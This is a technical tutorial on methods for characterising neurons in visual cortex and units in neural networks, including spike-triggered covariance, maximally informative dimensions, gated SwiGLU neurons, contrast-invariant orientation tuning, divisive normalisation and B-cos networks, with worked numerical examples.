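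Carandini and colleagues describe an experiment on simple cells in the cortex, in which Smyth and colleagues flashed 500 photographs to anaesthetised ferrets for 100 milliseconds each. Smyth and colleagues predicted each cell's responses by using a map of its receptive field as a filter, with no response curve. In the best case, the correlation between prediction and response was 0.73, or about 53% of the variance. Carandini and colleagues conclude that nonlinearities may weaken a simple cell's responses but probably don't change what triggers it. Other experiments support this conclusion only for the best stimulus. The filter accurately predicts the orientation and stripe width a cell prefers, but it overestimates how broadly the cell is tuned around them. Adding a threshold after the filter corrects many of these errors.

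Predictions for more varied cells are worse. Under simulated natural vision, a model of V1 neurons predicted about 40% of the explainable variance, the part that isn't noise. Unlike an LN model of the pixels, it used the image's power at each orientation and spatial frequency, which also lets it describe cells that respond alike to light and dark bars. In V4, a later visual area, unpublished work with a similar model gave about 10%. These figures date from 2005, and deep networks are now often used instead. The figures also come mainly from cells that fire a lot, since researchers searching with an electrode tend to find those first. Olshausen and Field estimated that experiments may have missed as much as 60% of the neurons in V1 for this reason.

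The new inputs should include a kind of stimulus that was not used to fit the model. The same review describes work by David and colleagues, who fitted separate models of V1 neurons to films that simulated natural vision, rapid sequences of natural images and rapid sequences of gratings. Each model predicted new responses to its own kind of stimulus better than responses to the other kinds, a weakness that held-out inputs of the original kind would not have exposed.

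Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms of Feature Selectivity and Invariance in Primary Visual Cortex*, counted how many filters each cell needs. They showed white Gaussian noise to six anaesthetised cats and fitted the model

r = F(g₁(h₁·x) + g₂(h₂·x) + …)

in which each filter hₖ has its own curve gₖ, and F turns the sum into a firing rate. Separate curves keep the model small. With eight values per filter, a completely general response function of four filters would need 4,096 numbers, while four separate curves need 32. They fitted the filters to four-fifths of the data and kept an extra filter only if it significantly improved the prediction of the remaining fifth. Of 197 units, 120 needed only one filter and 77 needed more, usually two. These counts are best read as minimums, because a weak filter may fail such a test simply for lack of data.

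### Selective units with an average of zero

Even when one direction is enough, the usual methods may not find it. For example, the unit r = (w·x)² depends only on the projection w·x, so it is an LN unit whose response curve is a parabola. It responds equally to x and −x, so its spike-triggered average and average gradient are both zero for white noise. Each gradient, 2(w·x)w, lies along the same line as w, but its sign varies with the input. Multiplying the gradient by itself removes the sign, so the matrix G still reveals w.

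Physiologists met this problem in *complex cells*, which respond to a bar of the right orientation whether it is light or dark and wherever it falls within the receptive field. The standard description is the *energy model*:

r = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²

The two filters contain the same stripes, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If an image contains these stripes at contrast c and shifted by an angle φ, its projections onto suitably scaled filters are c cos φ and c sin φ. The response is c², so at a given contrast the cell responds equally to the stripes at every shift, and no single direction describes it.

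*Spike-triggered covariance* (STC) finds such filters by comparing variances rather than means:

1. Weight each input by the response it evokes, as for the average.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the weighted inputs.
3. Subtract the covariance matrix of all the inputs.
4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the difference. A positive eigenvalue means that the inputs that drive the unit vary more than usual along that direction, and a negative one means that they vary less.
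5. Repeat the analysis with randomly reassigned responses, and discard any eigenvalue that could have arisen by chance.
6. Plot the mean response against the projection onto each remaining eigenvector.

Suppose a unit's response is r = z², where z = w·x, |w| = 1 and the inputs are white with variance 1. The weighted variance is E[z⁴]/E[z²] = 3 along w and 1 at right angles to it. The difference matrix is therefore 2wwᵀ, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector w. If strong projections of either sign suppress the unit instead, as with r = e^(−z²/2), the weighted variance along w is 1/2 and the eigenvalue is −1/2.

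In Dehghani's simulations, the average recovered an LN unit's filter with a correlation of 0.990. For an energy unit with one filter, the correlation was only 0.061 for the average but 0.989 for the leading STC eigenvector. An experimenter who computed only the average could have concluded that the energy unit had no preference, and a longer recording would have made that wrong conclusion seem more certain.

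Covariance can also miss a direction. If r = e^(w·x) and the inputs are Gaussian, the inputs that drive the unit have a shifted mean but unchanged covariance. The difference matrix is then zero, and only the average reveals w, so it makes sense to compute both the average and the covariance.

When eigenvalues are equal, STC identifies the plane containing the filters but not the filters themselves. In the energy model with two perpendicular filters of length 1, both eigenvalues are 1, and any other perpendicular pair of the same length in that plane fits equally well. Almasi and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their model, where different starting points gave different filters that lay in nearly the same subspace. They also warn that most methods force the filters to be perpendicular, so each filter may not correspond to a separate mechanism in the cell.

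The energy model is partly right for real complex cells. Carandini and colleagues report that STC found two significant eigenvectors for most complex cells in cats, shifted by about a quarter-cycle as expected. For some cells in monkeys, it found additional filters, including suppressive ones. The cat models predicted preferred orientation to within 3.6 degrees on average. They predicted responses to complex images better than models based on the spike-triggered average did, but for most cells their accuracy remained far below the limit set by noise.

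### Maximally informative dimensions

The STC calculation relies on Gaussian inputs, and Almasi and colleagues note that other inputs can bias it or create false filters. In 2004 Sharpee and colleagues proposed *maximally informative dimensions* (MID), which avoids this assumption. It searches for the direction v along which the projections of inputs that evoke a spike differ most from the projections of all inputs. *The Equivalence of Information-Theoretic and Likelihood-Based Methods for Neural Dimensionality Reduction* gives the quantity to maximise, which for one direction, with s = v·x, is

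I(v) = ∫ p(s | spike) log₂ [p(s | spike) / p(s)] ds

This is the information, in bits, that a single spike carries about the projection. An input that evokes two spikes counts twice in p(s | spike).

For example, let two pixels vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and let a unit with w = (2, 1) fire when the projection exceeds 2. The unit fires for one-sixteenth of all inputs. The average of those inputs is (0.83, 0.67), which is 12 degrees away from w. Whitening cannot correct this error here. Along w, the projection completely determines whether the unit fires, so a spike carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Along the average, some firing and silent inputs have the same projection, so a spike carries only 3.63 bits. MID therefore moves from the average to w.

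MID doesn't require a guess about the shape of the response curve. For r = (w·x)², the inputs that drive the unit have projections onto w that are far from zero on both sides. These projections are distributed differently from those of all inputs, even though the two means are equal, so MID can still find w. *Adaptation to Changes in Higher-Order Stimulus Statistics in the Salamander Retina* used MID because its stimuli were not Gaussian. As a check, it searched for one filter and then for two together, and for every neuron the single best filter lay in the plane spanned by the pair.

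Searching for several filters takes a lot of data because the distribution of their joint projections has many more bins to fill. *Analyzing multicomponent receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* fitted three filters to a V1 cell using 11,463 spikes evoked by 49,152 frames of natural stimuli. On new data, the three-filter model accounted for 73% of the information in the firing rate. The cell counted as simple by the usual test with moving gratings, although all three filters could be estimated reliably. This was a demonstration of the method, so it gives little evidence of how common such cells are.

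*Second Order Dimensionality Reduction Using Minimum and Maximum Mutual Information Models* avoids the joint distribution by making the list of inputs longer. It assumes that the response is a curve applied to a quadratic polynomial:

r = f(a + h·x + xᵀJx)

Adding the products of all pairs of pixels to the inputs turns the polynomial into a single projection, so MID needs to find only one direction in the expanded input space. The eigenvectors of J, the matrix of weights on those products, then give the filters. For the unit r = (w·x)², for example, J is wwᵀ. However, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of pixels.

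### Gated neurons in language models

Many language models contain large numbers of units that multiply two projections. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use a design called SwiGLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives each neuron in this design two reading vectors, a gate vector g and a linear input vector u. Its response is

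r = SiLU(g·x) (u·x)

Here SiLU(t) = tσ(t), and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. SiLU is close to zero when t is strongly negative and close to t when t is strongly positive. The layer multiplies r by a third vector, the neuron's output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream, the vector that the model's layers read from and add to.

| g·x | u·x | SiLU(g·x) | Response |
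|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.86 | 8.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.86 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 2.86 | −8.57 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 3 | −0.14 | −0.43 |
| −3 | −3 | −0.14 | 0.43 |

An input with u·x = 3 can produce a response of 8.57, 0 or −0.43, depending on the gate. A response of −8.57 is as large in magnitude as one of 8.57, but it adds the output vector to the residual stream with the opposite sign.

Now suppose that a researcher tries to describe this neuron by an average. Let the inputs be white Gaussian noise of variance 1, and let g and u have length 1 and be at right angles. Write a = g·x and b = u·x, so that

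x = a g + b u + x⊥

The numbers a and b and the remainder x⊥ are independent, and each averages zero. The mean response is E[SiLU(a)] E[b] = 0, so the usual formula, which divides by it, does not apply. The undivided average is

E[r x] = E[SiLU(a) a] E[b] g + E[SiLU(a)] E[b²] u + E[r] E[x⊥] = 0.21 u

The term with g disappears because E[b] = 0, and the term with x⊥ disappears because E[x⊥] = 0. The average therefore points exactly along u and contains nothing of g, though some of g would appear if g and u overlapped. The best possible curve on u·x accounts for only 12% of the variance, even though the average looks convincing because it matches a real weight vector of the neuron.

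When the inputs are projected onto g, the mean response is zero in every bin, so a plot of means alone would hide the gate's effect. The plot should also include the spread, because the standard deviation in each bin is |SiLU(a)|, which rises from 0 at a = 0 to 1.76 at a = 2. The gate sets the scale of the response, while u·x determines its size relative to that scale and, when the gate is open, its sign.

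A calculation like STC recovers the missing vector. Because the responses can be negative and average zero, it uses the undivided matrix

E[r x xᵀ] = ½ (g uᵀ + u gᵀ)

Its eigenvectors are (g + u)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (g − u)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. They span the plane that contains both weight vectors. The average already gives u, so g must lie along the line in that plane perpendicular to u.

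Researchers can read g and u from the model file, so in practice they are more likely to go wrong by describing the neuron by the texts that activate it most. For input vectors of a given length, the largest positive responses occur near the direction g + u and the most negative near g − u. A list of the top inputs would include cases where both projections are high, but would not show that reversing one projection reverses the response.

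The 2025 analysis of gated neurons sorts them into six classes according to which of their gate, input and output weight vectors are parallel or at right angles. Neurons in one class, called depletion neurons, remove the gate vector's direction from the residual stream. A label based only on such a neuron's inputs could lead readers to think the neuron adds a concept that it actually removes.

The large gate values in the table are not a rare special case. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) suppressed the nearly linear part of the gate, where g·x is large and positive, in trained models of two sizes, and performance fell in both. It also trained models with a different gate, whose output peaks when the projection onto the gate vector is 0.88 and falls as the projection grows further. These models learned about as well as the standard ones. A larger projection therefore does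 not always mean a stronger response, even along a single direction.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

A concept that a network represents across many units can also need more than one direction. Suppose a network placed the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1 in its activation space. The projection onto January's direction would be 1 for January, 0.87 for both February and December, and 0 for both April and October. The perpendicular direction in the same plane would separate the two months in each pair. If a researcher removed only the January direction, the network could still distinguish April from October.

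*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found something similar for a model's output language. Adding a vector along a single axis was enough to change the output language, but removing that axis didn't fully stop the model from producing the language, particularly in Spanish, where the script stayed the same. The paper concludes that language identity is probably spread over several dimensions and partly redundant, unlike truthfulness and refusal, which earlier research often isolated as single directions.

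This is reasonable evidence against a single language direction, though it doesn't show how many directions there are. A model might also infer the language again from the surrounding words after the intervention. In either case, a direction that is enough to switch a behaviour on may not contain all of the network's information about that behaviour.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes two properties that make a direction useful for steering. The direction stays the same across contexts, so that the step from "actress" to "actor" is roughly parallel to the step from "wife" to "husband", and moving along it changes the strength of the concept gradually. Sentiment can vary gradually from negative to positive, but the paper notes that magnitude may mean something different for categories without an order, such as languages or animals. Three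 languages that are all equally different from one another can't be placed on a single line, because they would form an equilateral triangle.

### The inputs that drive a neuron least

At a fixed stimulus strength, an LN unit with a rising response curve responds most along w and least along −w. For an image filter, −w is the same pattern with light and dark exchanged. A simple test is to find the input that drives the unit least and compare it with the negative of the input that drives it most. The test works only if the unit's activity can fall below its usual level, because a unit that is already silent for most inputs has no single input that drives it least.

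In 2026, researchers applied this idea to neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex, V1 and V4. They recorded from two monkeys for each area, showing 7,500 to 15,000 different natural images per session. No animal could look at enough images to find a neuron's extreme responses reliably, so the researchers trained *digital twins*, deep networks that predict each neuron's responses. They kept the neurons whose average responses to new images had a correlation above 0.4 with the predictions. This left 443 of the 453 neurons recorded in V1 and 205 of the 394 in V4.

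To find the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses, they then ran 1.2 million natural images through the digital twins and ranked the results. They also adjusted noise images step by step to make the predicted response as high or as low as possible. All images had the same norm within the neuron's receptive field, so that an image would not produce a higher response merely because it was brighter or had more contrast.

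Many neurons were active even when the monkey saw a plain grey screen, and natural images could raise or lower their activity. For these neurons, the least exciting images were as similar to one another as the most exciting images were. In V1, the two sets could differ in orientation, stripe width, position and texture at once. The researchers ran the same search on simulated cells. The least exciting images for simulated simple cells were shifted versions of their preferred pattern, while those for simulated complex cells had no consistent pattern, so neither standard model explained the recorded neurons.

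Having two features does not by itself mean that a unit needs two directions. If r = 10 + p·x − q·x, the feature p raises the response and q lowers it, but the unit simply projects its input onto p − q. The following unit is different:

r = 10 + max(0, p·x) − max(0, q·x)

Suppose p and q are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Among inputs of length 1, p drives the unit most, with a response of 11, and q drives it least, with a response of 9. An LN unit that preferred p would respond least to −p, but −p leaves this unit's response at 10. For white noise of variance 1, regression gives the direction p − q, which is 45 degrees away from the input that drives the unit most. A straight-line fit to the projection onto that direction accounts for 73% of the variance in the response, so a researcher could easily accept the LN model. The researcher could detect the problem from the gradients, which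 point along p for some inputs and along −q for others.

Recorded responses support part of the macaque result. Among the images the researchers had shown repeatedly, those with the lowest predicted responses brought the more active neurons below their resting rate. For neurons that were silent most of the time, the digital twins could predict which image would excite them most but not which would excite them least. Separately trained networks also gave consistent predictions of which images were extreme. However, the researchers did not show the monkeys the newly found extreme images, so the finer details of what suppresses each neuron remain predictions.

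The equal norms are also a weaker control than they appear. The researchers point out that equal norm fixes an image's overall contrast but not its *effective contrast* for a nonlinear cell, which also depends on how that contrast is arranged. They therefore cannot rule out that contrast causes some of the differences between images, especially between images that suppress the neurons.

Two reference images also explain only a modest part of how a neuron responds between the two extremes. The researchers scored about 200,000 natural images by their similarity to a V4 neuron's most and least exciting images, then used the two scores to predict its response. For the more active neurons, the scores explained 23% of the variance in the digital twin's predicted responses, compared with 4% with random reference images. Replacing only the least exciting image with a random one made the scores less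 predictive for these neurons, but hardly affected the results for neurons that were mostly silent.

Researchers often label artificial units by examining only the inputs that activate them most. This leaves out half the range of a unit that can fall well below its usual level, such as a gated neuron, and two units with the same top inputs may have quite different lowest inputs. The lowest inputs are less useful for an SAE latent that cannot go below zero, because most inputs tie at zero. The latent's score before the cut-off still ranks them, but that score is a projection plus a constant, so the ranking contains no second feature of the kind found in the cortex. For any unit, a sample from the middle of the range is also worth reading, because inputs with the same projection but different responses are easiest to find there.

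## Separating a strong input from a well-matched one

Even if a unit passes these checks and its response depends on a single projection, a strong input can produce the same response as a well-matched one, as the thin line and the faint edge did in the toy edge detector. Take a direction w of length 1 and two inputs. Input A has a norm of 2 and a cosine of 0.9 with w, which puts it 26 degrees away. Input B has a norm of 9 and a cosine of 0.2, so it is 78 degrees away, not far from a right angle. Their projections are

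w·A = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

w·B = 9 × 0.2 = 1.8

An LN unit responds with f(w·x), which is f(1.8) for both inputs, whatever the curve f is. Later layers cannot separate A from B either if they receive only this number. The inputs differ only in the part at right angles to w, which has a length of 0.87 for A and 8.82 for B, and the projection discards that part. Other units in the layer may respond to it, so the network may distinguish the two inputs easily, but a researcher who looks only at this unit cannot.

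### What a threshold does

A threshold might seem to screen out poor matches. What it screens out is small projections, and a poor match gets through if it is strong enough. Consider the unit

r = max(0, c cos θ − 1)

where c is the input's contrast, |x|. At c = 1.2 the unit responds only to inputs within 34 degrees of w, because c cos θ falls to 1 at that angle. At c = 5 it responds to anything within 78 degrees. Physiologists usually report a different measure, the half-width at half-height, which is the angle at which the response falls to half its peak. For this unit that angle satisfies cos θ = (c + 1)/(2c), which gives 24 degrees at c = 1.2 and 53 degrees at c = 5. The same unit therefore looks selective when tested with faint inputs and unselective when tested with strong ones. This is the *iceberg effect*: the higher the iceberg rises, the broader the part above the waterline.

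Some curves don't have this effect. With the threshold at zero, r = max(0, c cos θ) has a half-width of 60 degrees at every contrast. Raising the projection to a power p narrows the tuning but still keeps its width constant, because contrast and angle become separate factors:

r = (c cos θ)^p = c^p cos^p θ

For p = 2, the half-width is 45 degrees at any contrast. The unit is still an LN unit, though, and its response to both A and B is 1.8² = 3.24. A unit can therefore have a constant tuning width without distinguishing a strong input from a well-matched one.

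### Orientation tuning in visual cortex

In the classical account, a simple cell in the visual cortex is a filter followed by a threshold, so its orientation tuning should broaden as contrast rises. Alitto and Usrey (2004), in *Influence of Contrast on Orientation and Temporal Frequency Tuning*, tested this in 13 anaesthetised ferrets. They showed each cell drifting stripes at many orientations and at several contrasts that covered the cell's range of response. At full contrast, the tuning curve's half-width at half-height averaged 16.6 degrees for simple cells and 23.7 degrees for complex cells. Changing the contrast by 50 percentage points altered a typical cell's half-width by only 0.08 degrees. They also found no significant difference between the half-widths at each cell's highest and lowest contrasts.

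We can compare how the width changes with contrast here and in the toy unit, but these angles are not directly comparable with the toy unit's. Rotating stripes by 20 degrees on a screen does not rotate the image vector by 20 degrees in pixel space. With only a few stripes in the receptive field, a small rotation can make the original and rotated images nearly perpendicular as vectors.

A second measure, *circular variance*, did change. It uses the responses to all orientations and ranges from 0 for a cell that responds to only one of them to 1 for a cell that responds equally to all. Alitto and Usrey found that it fell as contrast rose, partly because the response to the orientation perpendicular to the preferred one changed relative to the peak. By this measure the cells were more selective at high contrast, which is the opposite of the iceberg effect. Some of the fall could come from firing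 at rest, which they did not subtract. Suppose a cell fires once per second at rest, and the stripes add an average of one spike per second at low contrast and nine at high contrast. If the added response has a circular variance of 0.2 at both contrasts, the total response has a circular variance of 0.6 at low contrast and 0.28 at high contrast.

The result also depends on how long the stimulus lasts. Nowak and Barone (2009), in *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells*, note that the earlier demonstrations came from cats, ferrets and squirrels, usually with presentations of about four seconds. That is long enough for cells to adapt to the contrast, whereas the eyes normally rest on one spot for only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Nowak and Barone flashed stationary stripes for 0.2 seconds to six anaesthetised marmosets, mixing 16 orientations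 with three contrasts chosen for each cell to evoke about 20–25%, 50% and 80–90% of its maximum response. The median tuning width was 89% of the high-contrast width at medium contrast and 76% at low contrast.

A plain threshold can produce a fall to about 76%. If the toy unit never receives an input stronger than c = 5, its maximum response is 4. Contrasts of 1.9, 3 and 4.4 then evoke 22.5%, 50% and 85% of that maximum, with half-widths of 40, 48 and 52 degrees. The widths at low and medium contrast are therefore 77% and 92% of the width at high contrast. These ratios depend on where the range of contrasts ends, so the agreement is weak evidence that marmoset cells work like the toy unit, but it does mean that the iceberg effect is still possible for brief stimuli.

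To separate the effect of adaptation from the difference between species, Nowak and Barone then kept the contrast constant for blocks of more than 20 seconds, still flashing each orientation for 0.2 seconds. Tuning at medium and high contrast no longer differed significantly, and the width at low contrast rose to 85% of that at high contrast. Adaptation therefore explains part of the constancy but did not fully restore it in these animals.

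### Explanations for constant tuning width

*Inhibition, Spike Threshold, and Stimulus Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex* (Priebe and Ferster, 2008) describes two views of where orientation selectivity comes from. In feedforward models, it comes entirely from how inputs from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, converge on each cortical cell. Feedback models add inhibition between cortical neurons, which sharpens the selectivity.

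The simplest feedforward models have trouble explaining why tuning width stays constant as contrast changes. Relay cells respond to stripes of any orientation, so the total input to a simple cell grows with contrast even when the stripes are perpendicular to its preferred orientation. If perpendicular stripes provide 30% as much input as preferred ones, a cell with a threshold of 1 fires at every orientation once the input from preferred stripes exceeds 3.3. Most real simple cells fire little or not at all to perpendicular stripes, even at high contrast.

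In *The Contribution of Noise to Contrast Invariance of Orientation Tuning*, Anderson, Lampl and colleagues compared the spikes of single cells in the cat with the voltage across the cell membrane, and found that the tuning of both kept its width as contrast changed. Random fluctuations in voltage can explain this despite the threshold, because they sometimes push a cell over it when the average input is too weak to do so. The added responses at the edges of the tuning curve widen it most at low contrast. In the toy unit without noise, the half-width is 24 degrees at c = 1.2 and 53 degrees at c = 5. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to c cos θ before the threshold gives half-widths of 50 and 53 degrees, measured above the resting response.

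Noise of constant size doesn't solve the problem, because the perpendicular input still rises towards the threshold as contrast increases. *The Effects of Short-Term Synaptic Depression at Thalamocortical Synapses on Orientation Tuning* attributes the constant tuning width of simple cells in anaesthetised cats to two further factors. The voltage response to perpendicular stripes is weaker than the thalamic input alone would produce, and the voltage noise shrinks as contrast rises. For example, if the average voltage rises from 0.7 below the threshold to 0.4 below it, noise that shrinks to 57% of its former size keeps the threshold the same number of standard deviations away. The noise shrinks largely because the thalamic input becomes steadier. The cause of the weaker voltage response is unknown, but it may be inhibition that grows with contrast equally at all orientations.

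There is evidence for the change in noise in awake monkeys as well as anaesthetised cats. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* reports that the monkeys' spike counts vary less, relative to their mean, at high contrast. It interprets the variability as a representation of uncertainty, which is greater when the image is faint, but the measurement supports the noise explanation whether or not that interpretation is right.

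These mechanisms can keep a cell's tuning width constant without making its response distinguish A from B. If the noise has the same size for every input, the average response still depends only on the projection, though the curve is smoother. When noise or inhibition changes with contrast, the response also depends separately on the input's strength, but the cell still fires more for a strong input than for a faint one of the same orientation.

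### Divisive normalisation

*Divisive normalisation* changes the response more directly, by dividing it by a measure of overall stimulus strength. A simple version is

r = w·x / (1 + |x|)

Input A now gives 1.8/3 = 0.60 and input B gives 1.8/10 = 0.18. A threshold of 0.5 after the division lets A through and blocks B. No threshold on the projection could do this, because the projection is 1.8 for both inputs.

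When an input's norm is much less than 1, the divisor is close to 1 and r is nearly the projection, and as the norm grows well beyond 1, r approaches cos θ. The constant 1 in the divisor sets the strength at which the unit shifts between these two behaviors, and it keeps the unit from responding strongly to faint noise that happens to match w. The response still depends partly on strength, so a perfectly matched input with a norm of 0.22 gives 0.18, the same response as B.

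A nerve cell has no direct access to |x|, but the summed activity of a large and varied group of neighbours can substitute for it. This works because Σ(wᵢ·x)² = |x|² when the directions wᵢ have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and span the space. The units then compete, because an input that drives the neighbours also increases the divisor. Nowak and Barone distinguish this process, which seems almost instantaneous, from the slow adaptation in their experiment.

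Normalisation is easy to confuse with a response curve that levels off. Alitto and Usrey found that ferret cortical cells reached half their maximum response at an average contrast of only 16.7%, and flattened before full contrast. They fitted the response to contrast C with

R(C) = K Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + C₅₀ⁿ)

where K is the maximum, C₅₀ is the contrast that evokes half of it, and n sets the steepness. Two quite different units can produce this curve. With n = 2 and C₅₀ = K = 1, they are

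r₁ = (c cos θ)² / (1 + (c cos θ)²)

r₂ = (c cos θ)² / (1 + c²)

The first is an LN unit whose response curve levels off, and the second is normalised. When the input matches w perfectly, both give c²/(1 + c²), so varying contrast at the best orientation cannot distinguish them, but their tuning widths differ. The half-width of r₁ grows from 55 degrees at c = 1 to 79 degrees at c = 5, because the response levels off at the peak before it does at the sides. The half-width of r₂ is 45 degrees at every contrast. The ferret cells had the same tuning width at contrasts where the response was still rising and at contrasts where it had levelled off, which fits r₂ better than r₁. This result doesn't prove that the cells divide by anything, since other mechanisms can also scale the whole tuning curve by the same factor.

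When a unit is normalised, the part of its input at right angles to w lowers its response, so it is no longer an LN unit of that input. Inputs with the same projection onto w should therefore give different responses, which should be visible as a spread of responses within a bin of projections.

### B-cos units

Engineers can also build a preference for good matches into an artificial unit. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced the projection in image-recognition networks with

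r = |x| |cos θ|^B × sign(cos θ)

where w has length 1 and the exponent B is at least 1. This is the ordinary projection multiplied by |cos θ|^(B−1). With B = 2, input A gives 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 and input B gives 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Unlike a cosine, the response still doubles when the norm doubles. Input B would need a norm of 40.5, more than four times its present one, to equal A's response.

The response is at most |x|, and it reaches |x| only if the input and w point the same way. Training that rewards large outputs for the correct class therefore pushes the weights towards the inputs of that class. Böhle and colleagues illustrated this with two small classification problems that shared one cluster of points but differed in the other. An ordinary linear classifier needed very different weights in the two problems. As B increased, the best weights for the shared cluster came to point at that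 cluster in both problems. In the earlier terms, the ordinary classifier learned a filter, which depends on what it must exclude, and increasing B moved the weights towards the pattern.

Bright regions of an image can dominate such a network because strength still matters. To reduce this bias, Böhle and colleagues encoded each pixel with six numbers instead of three: its red, green and blue values and 1 minus each of them. In the old encoding, a black pixel, (0, 0, 0), had a norm of 0 and a white one had a norm of 1.73, but in the new encoding both have a norm of 1.73. Bright red and a red half as bright used to point in the same direction, and now they are 24 degrees apart. Their difference in brightness used to be purely a difference in strength and is now partly a difference in match, so what counts as strength depends on how the researcher encodes the input.

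For any one input, a B-cos network without added constants is equivalent to multiplying the input by a single matrix, which researchers can read as an explanation of the output. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to networks that process graphs, notes that ordinary networks built from max(0, ·) units have a similar matrix. But a B-cos network produces large activations only when its weights match the input, which makes the rows of its matrix easier to interpret.

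Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *B-cos LM*. They converted three pretrained models, including BERT, into B-cos networks with B = 1.5 and trained them to classify news topics, film reviews and hate speech. For BERT, accuracy fell by about 1% on news and hate speech and by 4.21 points on film reviews. To test the explanations, they masked the words each explanation ranked most important and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On average, it fell 14.63 points more with B-cos explanations than with the best standard methods applied to conventional BERT.

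That comparison varies both the model and the explanation method. On the same B-cos model, the advantage over the best standard method was about 5 points for film reviews, 6 for news and 15 for hate speech. On two of the three datasets, this is smaller than the advantage in the earlier comparison.

Raising B, which puts more emphasis on match, did not always improve results. On hate speech, accuracy rose slightly until B reached 1.25 and then declined, while the masking score peaked at about 1.5. At B = 2.5, the model gave more weight to marker tokens without content and relied more on individual words. In the test data, 49% of the examples containing the word "black" were labeled toxic. Conventional BERT classified 53% of them as toxic, while the B-cos models classified 60% as toxic at B = 1, 57% at B = 1.5 and 74% at B = 2.5, so the exponent cannot be the only cause. The experiments covered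 only text classifiers, so they don't show how B-cos units would behave in a model that generates text.

### Varying norm and cosine independently

A researcher who knows a unit's direction can measure how much its response depends on strength and how much on match:

1. Choose a vector v of length 1 at right angles to w, and build inputs x = n(cos θ ŵ + sin θ v), where ŵ = w/|w|. Changing n then changes only the strength, and changing θ changes only the match.
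2. Record the responses for a grid of values of n and cos θ, and plot them over both. Repeat with several choices of v.
3. Where the responses are positive, fit ln r = a ln n + b ln cos θ + constant. The number a is the exponent on the norm, and b is the exponent on the cosine.
4. Rank a set of natural inputs by response, then rank them again with their norms matched.

The output of any LN unit depends on n and cos θ only through their product, so doubling the norm has the same effect as doubling the cosine. The table starts from an input with a norm of 2 and a cosine of 0.45, and doubles each in turn.

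| Unit | Start | Norm doubled | Cosine doubled | Norm exponent | Cosine exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared projection | 0.81 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 2 | 2 |
| Projection above a threshold of 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Normalised, w·x/(1 + \|x\|) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 1 |
| B-cos with B = 2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 1 | 2 |
| Cosine alone | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
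| Norm alone | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Equal exponents mean the response depends on strength and match together, as in an LN unit. Both exponents can be large, as they are just above a threshold, so their ratio is what matters. A norm exponent near zero suggests that the unit responds to match, and a cosine exponent near zero suggests strength. If both are positive but the cosine exponent is clearly larger, the unit favours match without ignoring strength. If the responses change with the choice of v, the unit depends on more than the norm and one cosine, so a single pair of exponents will not describe it.

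The exponents can vary across the grid. For the normalised unit, the local norm exponent is 1/(1 + n), which falls from 0.91 at n = 0.1 to 0.10 at n = 9. Fitting a single exponent to the whole range would hide this variation, so it is better to look at the plot first. Discarding zero responses also removes the region where a threshold acts, so the fit should cover only a part of the grid where the unit is active throughout.

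The effect of changing the norm also depends on where in the network the researcher changes it. Many networks rescale their activations before passing them to a layer, and multiplying the activations by 2 just before that step has little or no effect on the units after it. Very large or small values of n may also take the network outside its normal operating range. Natural inputs avoid that problem, but their norms and cosines are often correlated, and the fit then cannot separate the two exponents well. Given the marmoset results, the answer for nerve cells may also depend on whether the contrasts come in random order or in long blocks.

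Suppose a dataset contains A and B, an input C with a norm of 12 and a cosine of 0.2, and an input D with a norm of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.98. Ranked by projection, C comes first with 2.40, A and B tie at 1.80, and D is last with 1.47. Ranked again with every norm set to 2, D comes first with 1.96, followed by A with 1.80, while B and C both fall to 0.40. A researcher who labelled the unit by its top input in the first ranking would describe C, which is tied with B for the worst match in the set. If both rankings lead to the same label, input strength is unlikely to be responsible for it. A text usually can't be rescaled, but the researcher can compare texts whose activations have nearly the same norm. For a nonlinear unit, though, inputs with matched norms can still differ in effective contrast, as the images in the macaque study may have.

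### When strength is the signal

A unit often should measure how much of a feature is present, and the cosine can obscure this. Suppose that a layer's activations are sums of features, and that a feature of size 3 lies along w. If unrelated content of norm 4 lies at right angles to it, the whole vector has a norm of 5 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.60. If the unrelated content has a norm of 10, the whole vector has a norm of 10.44 and the cosine falls to 0.29. The feature has not changed, and the projection is 3 in both cases. A cosine threshold of 0.5 would detect the feature in the first case but miss it in the second, only because the network was representing more at once.

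Normalised and B-cos units have the same weakness to different degrees:

| Score | A | B | Feature of 3 beside 4 | Feature of 3 beside 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.80 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| w·x/(1 + \|x\|) | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| B-cos with B = 2 | 1.62 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| Cosine | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

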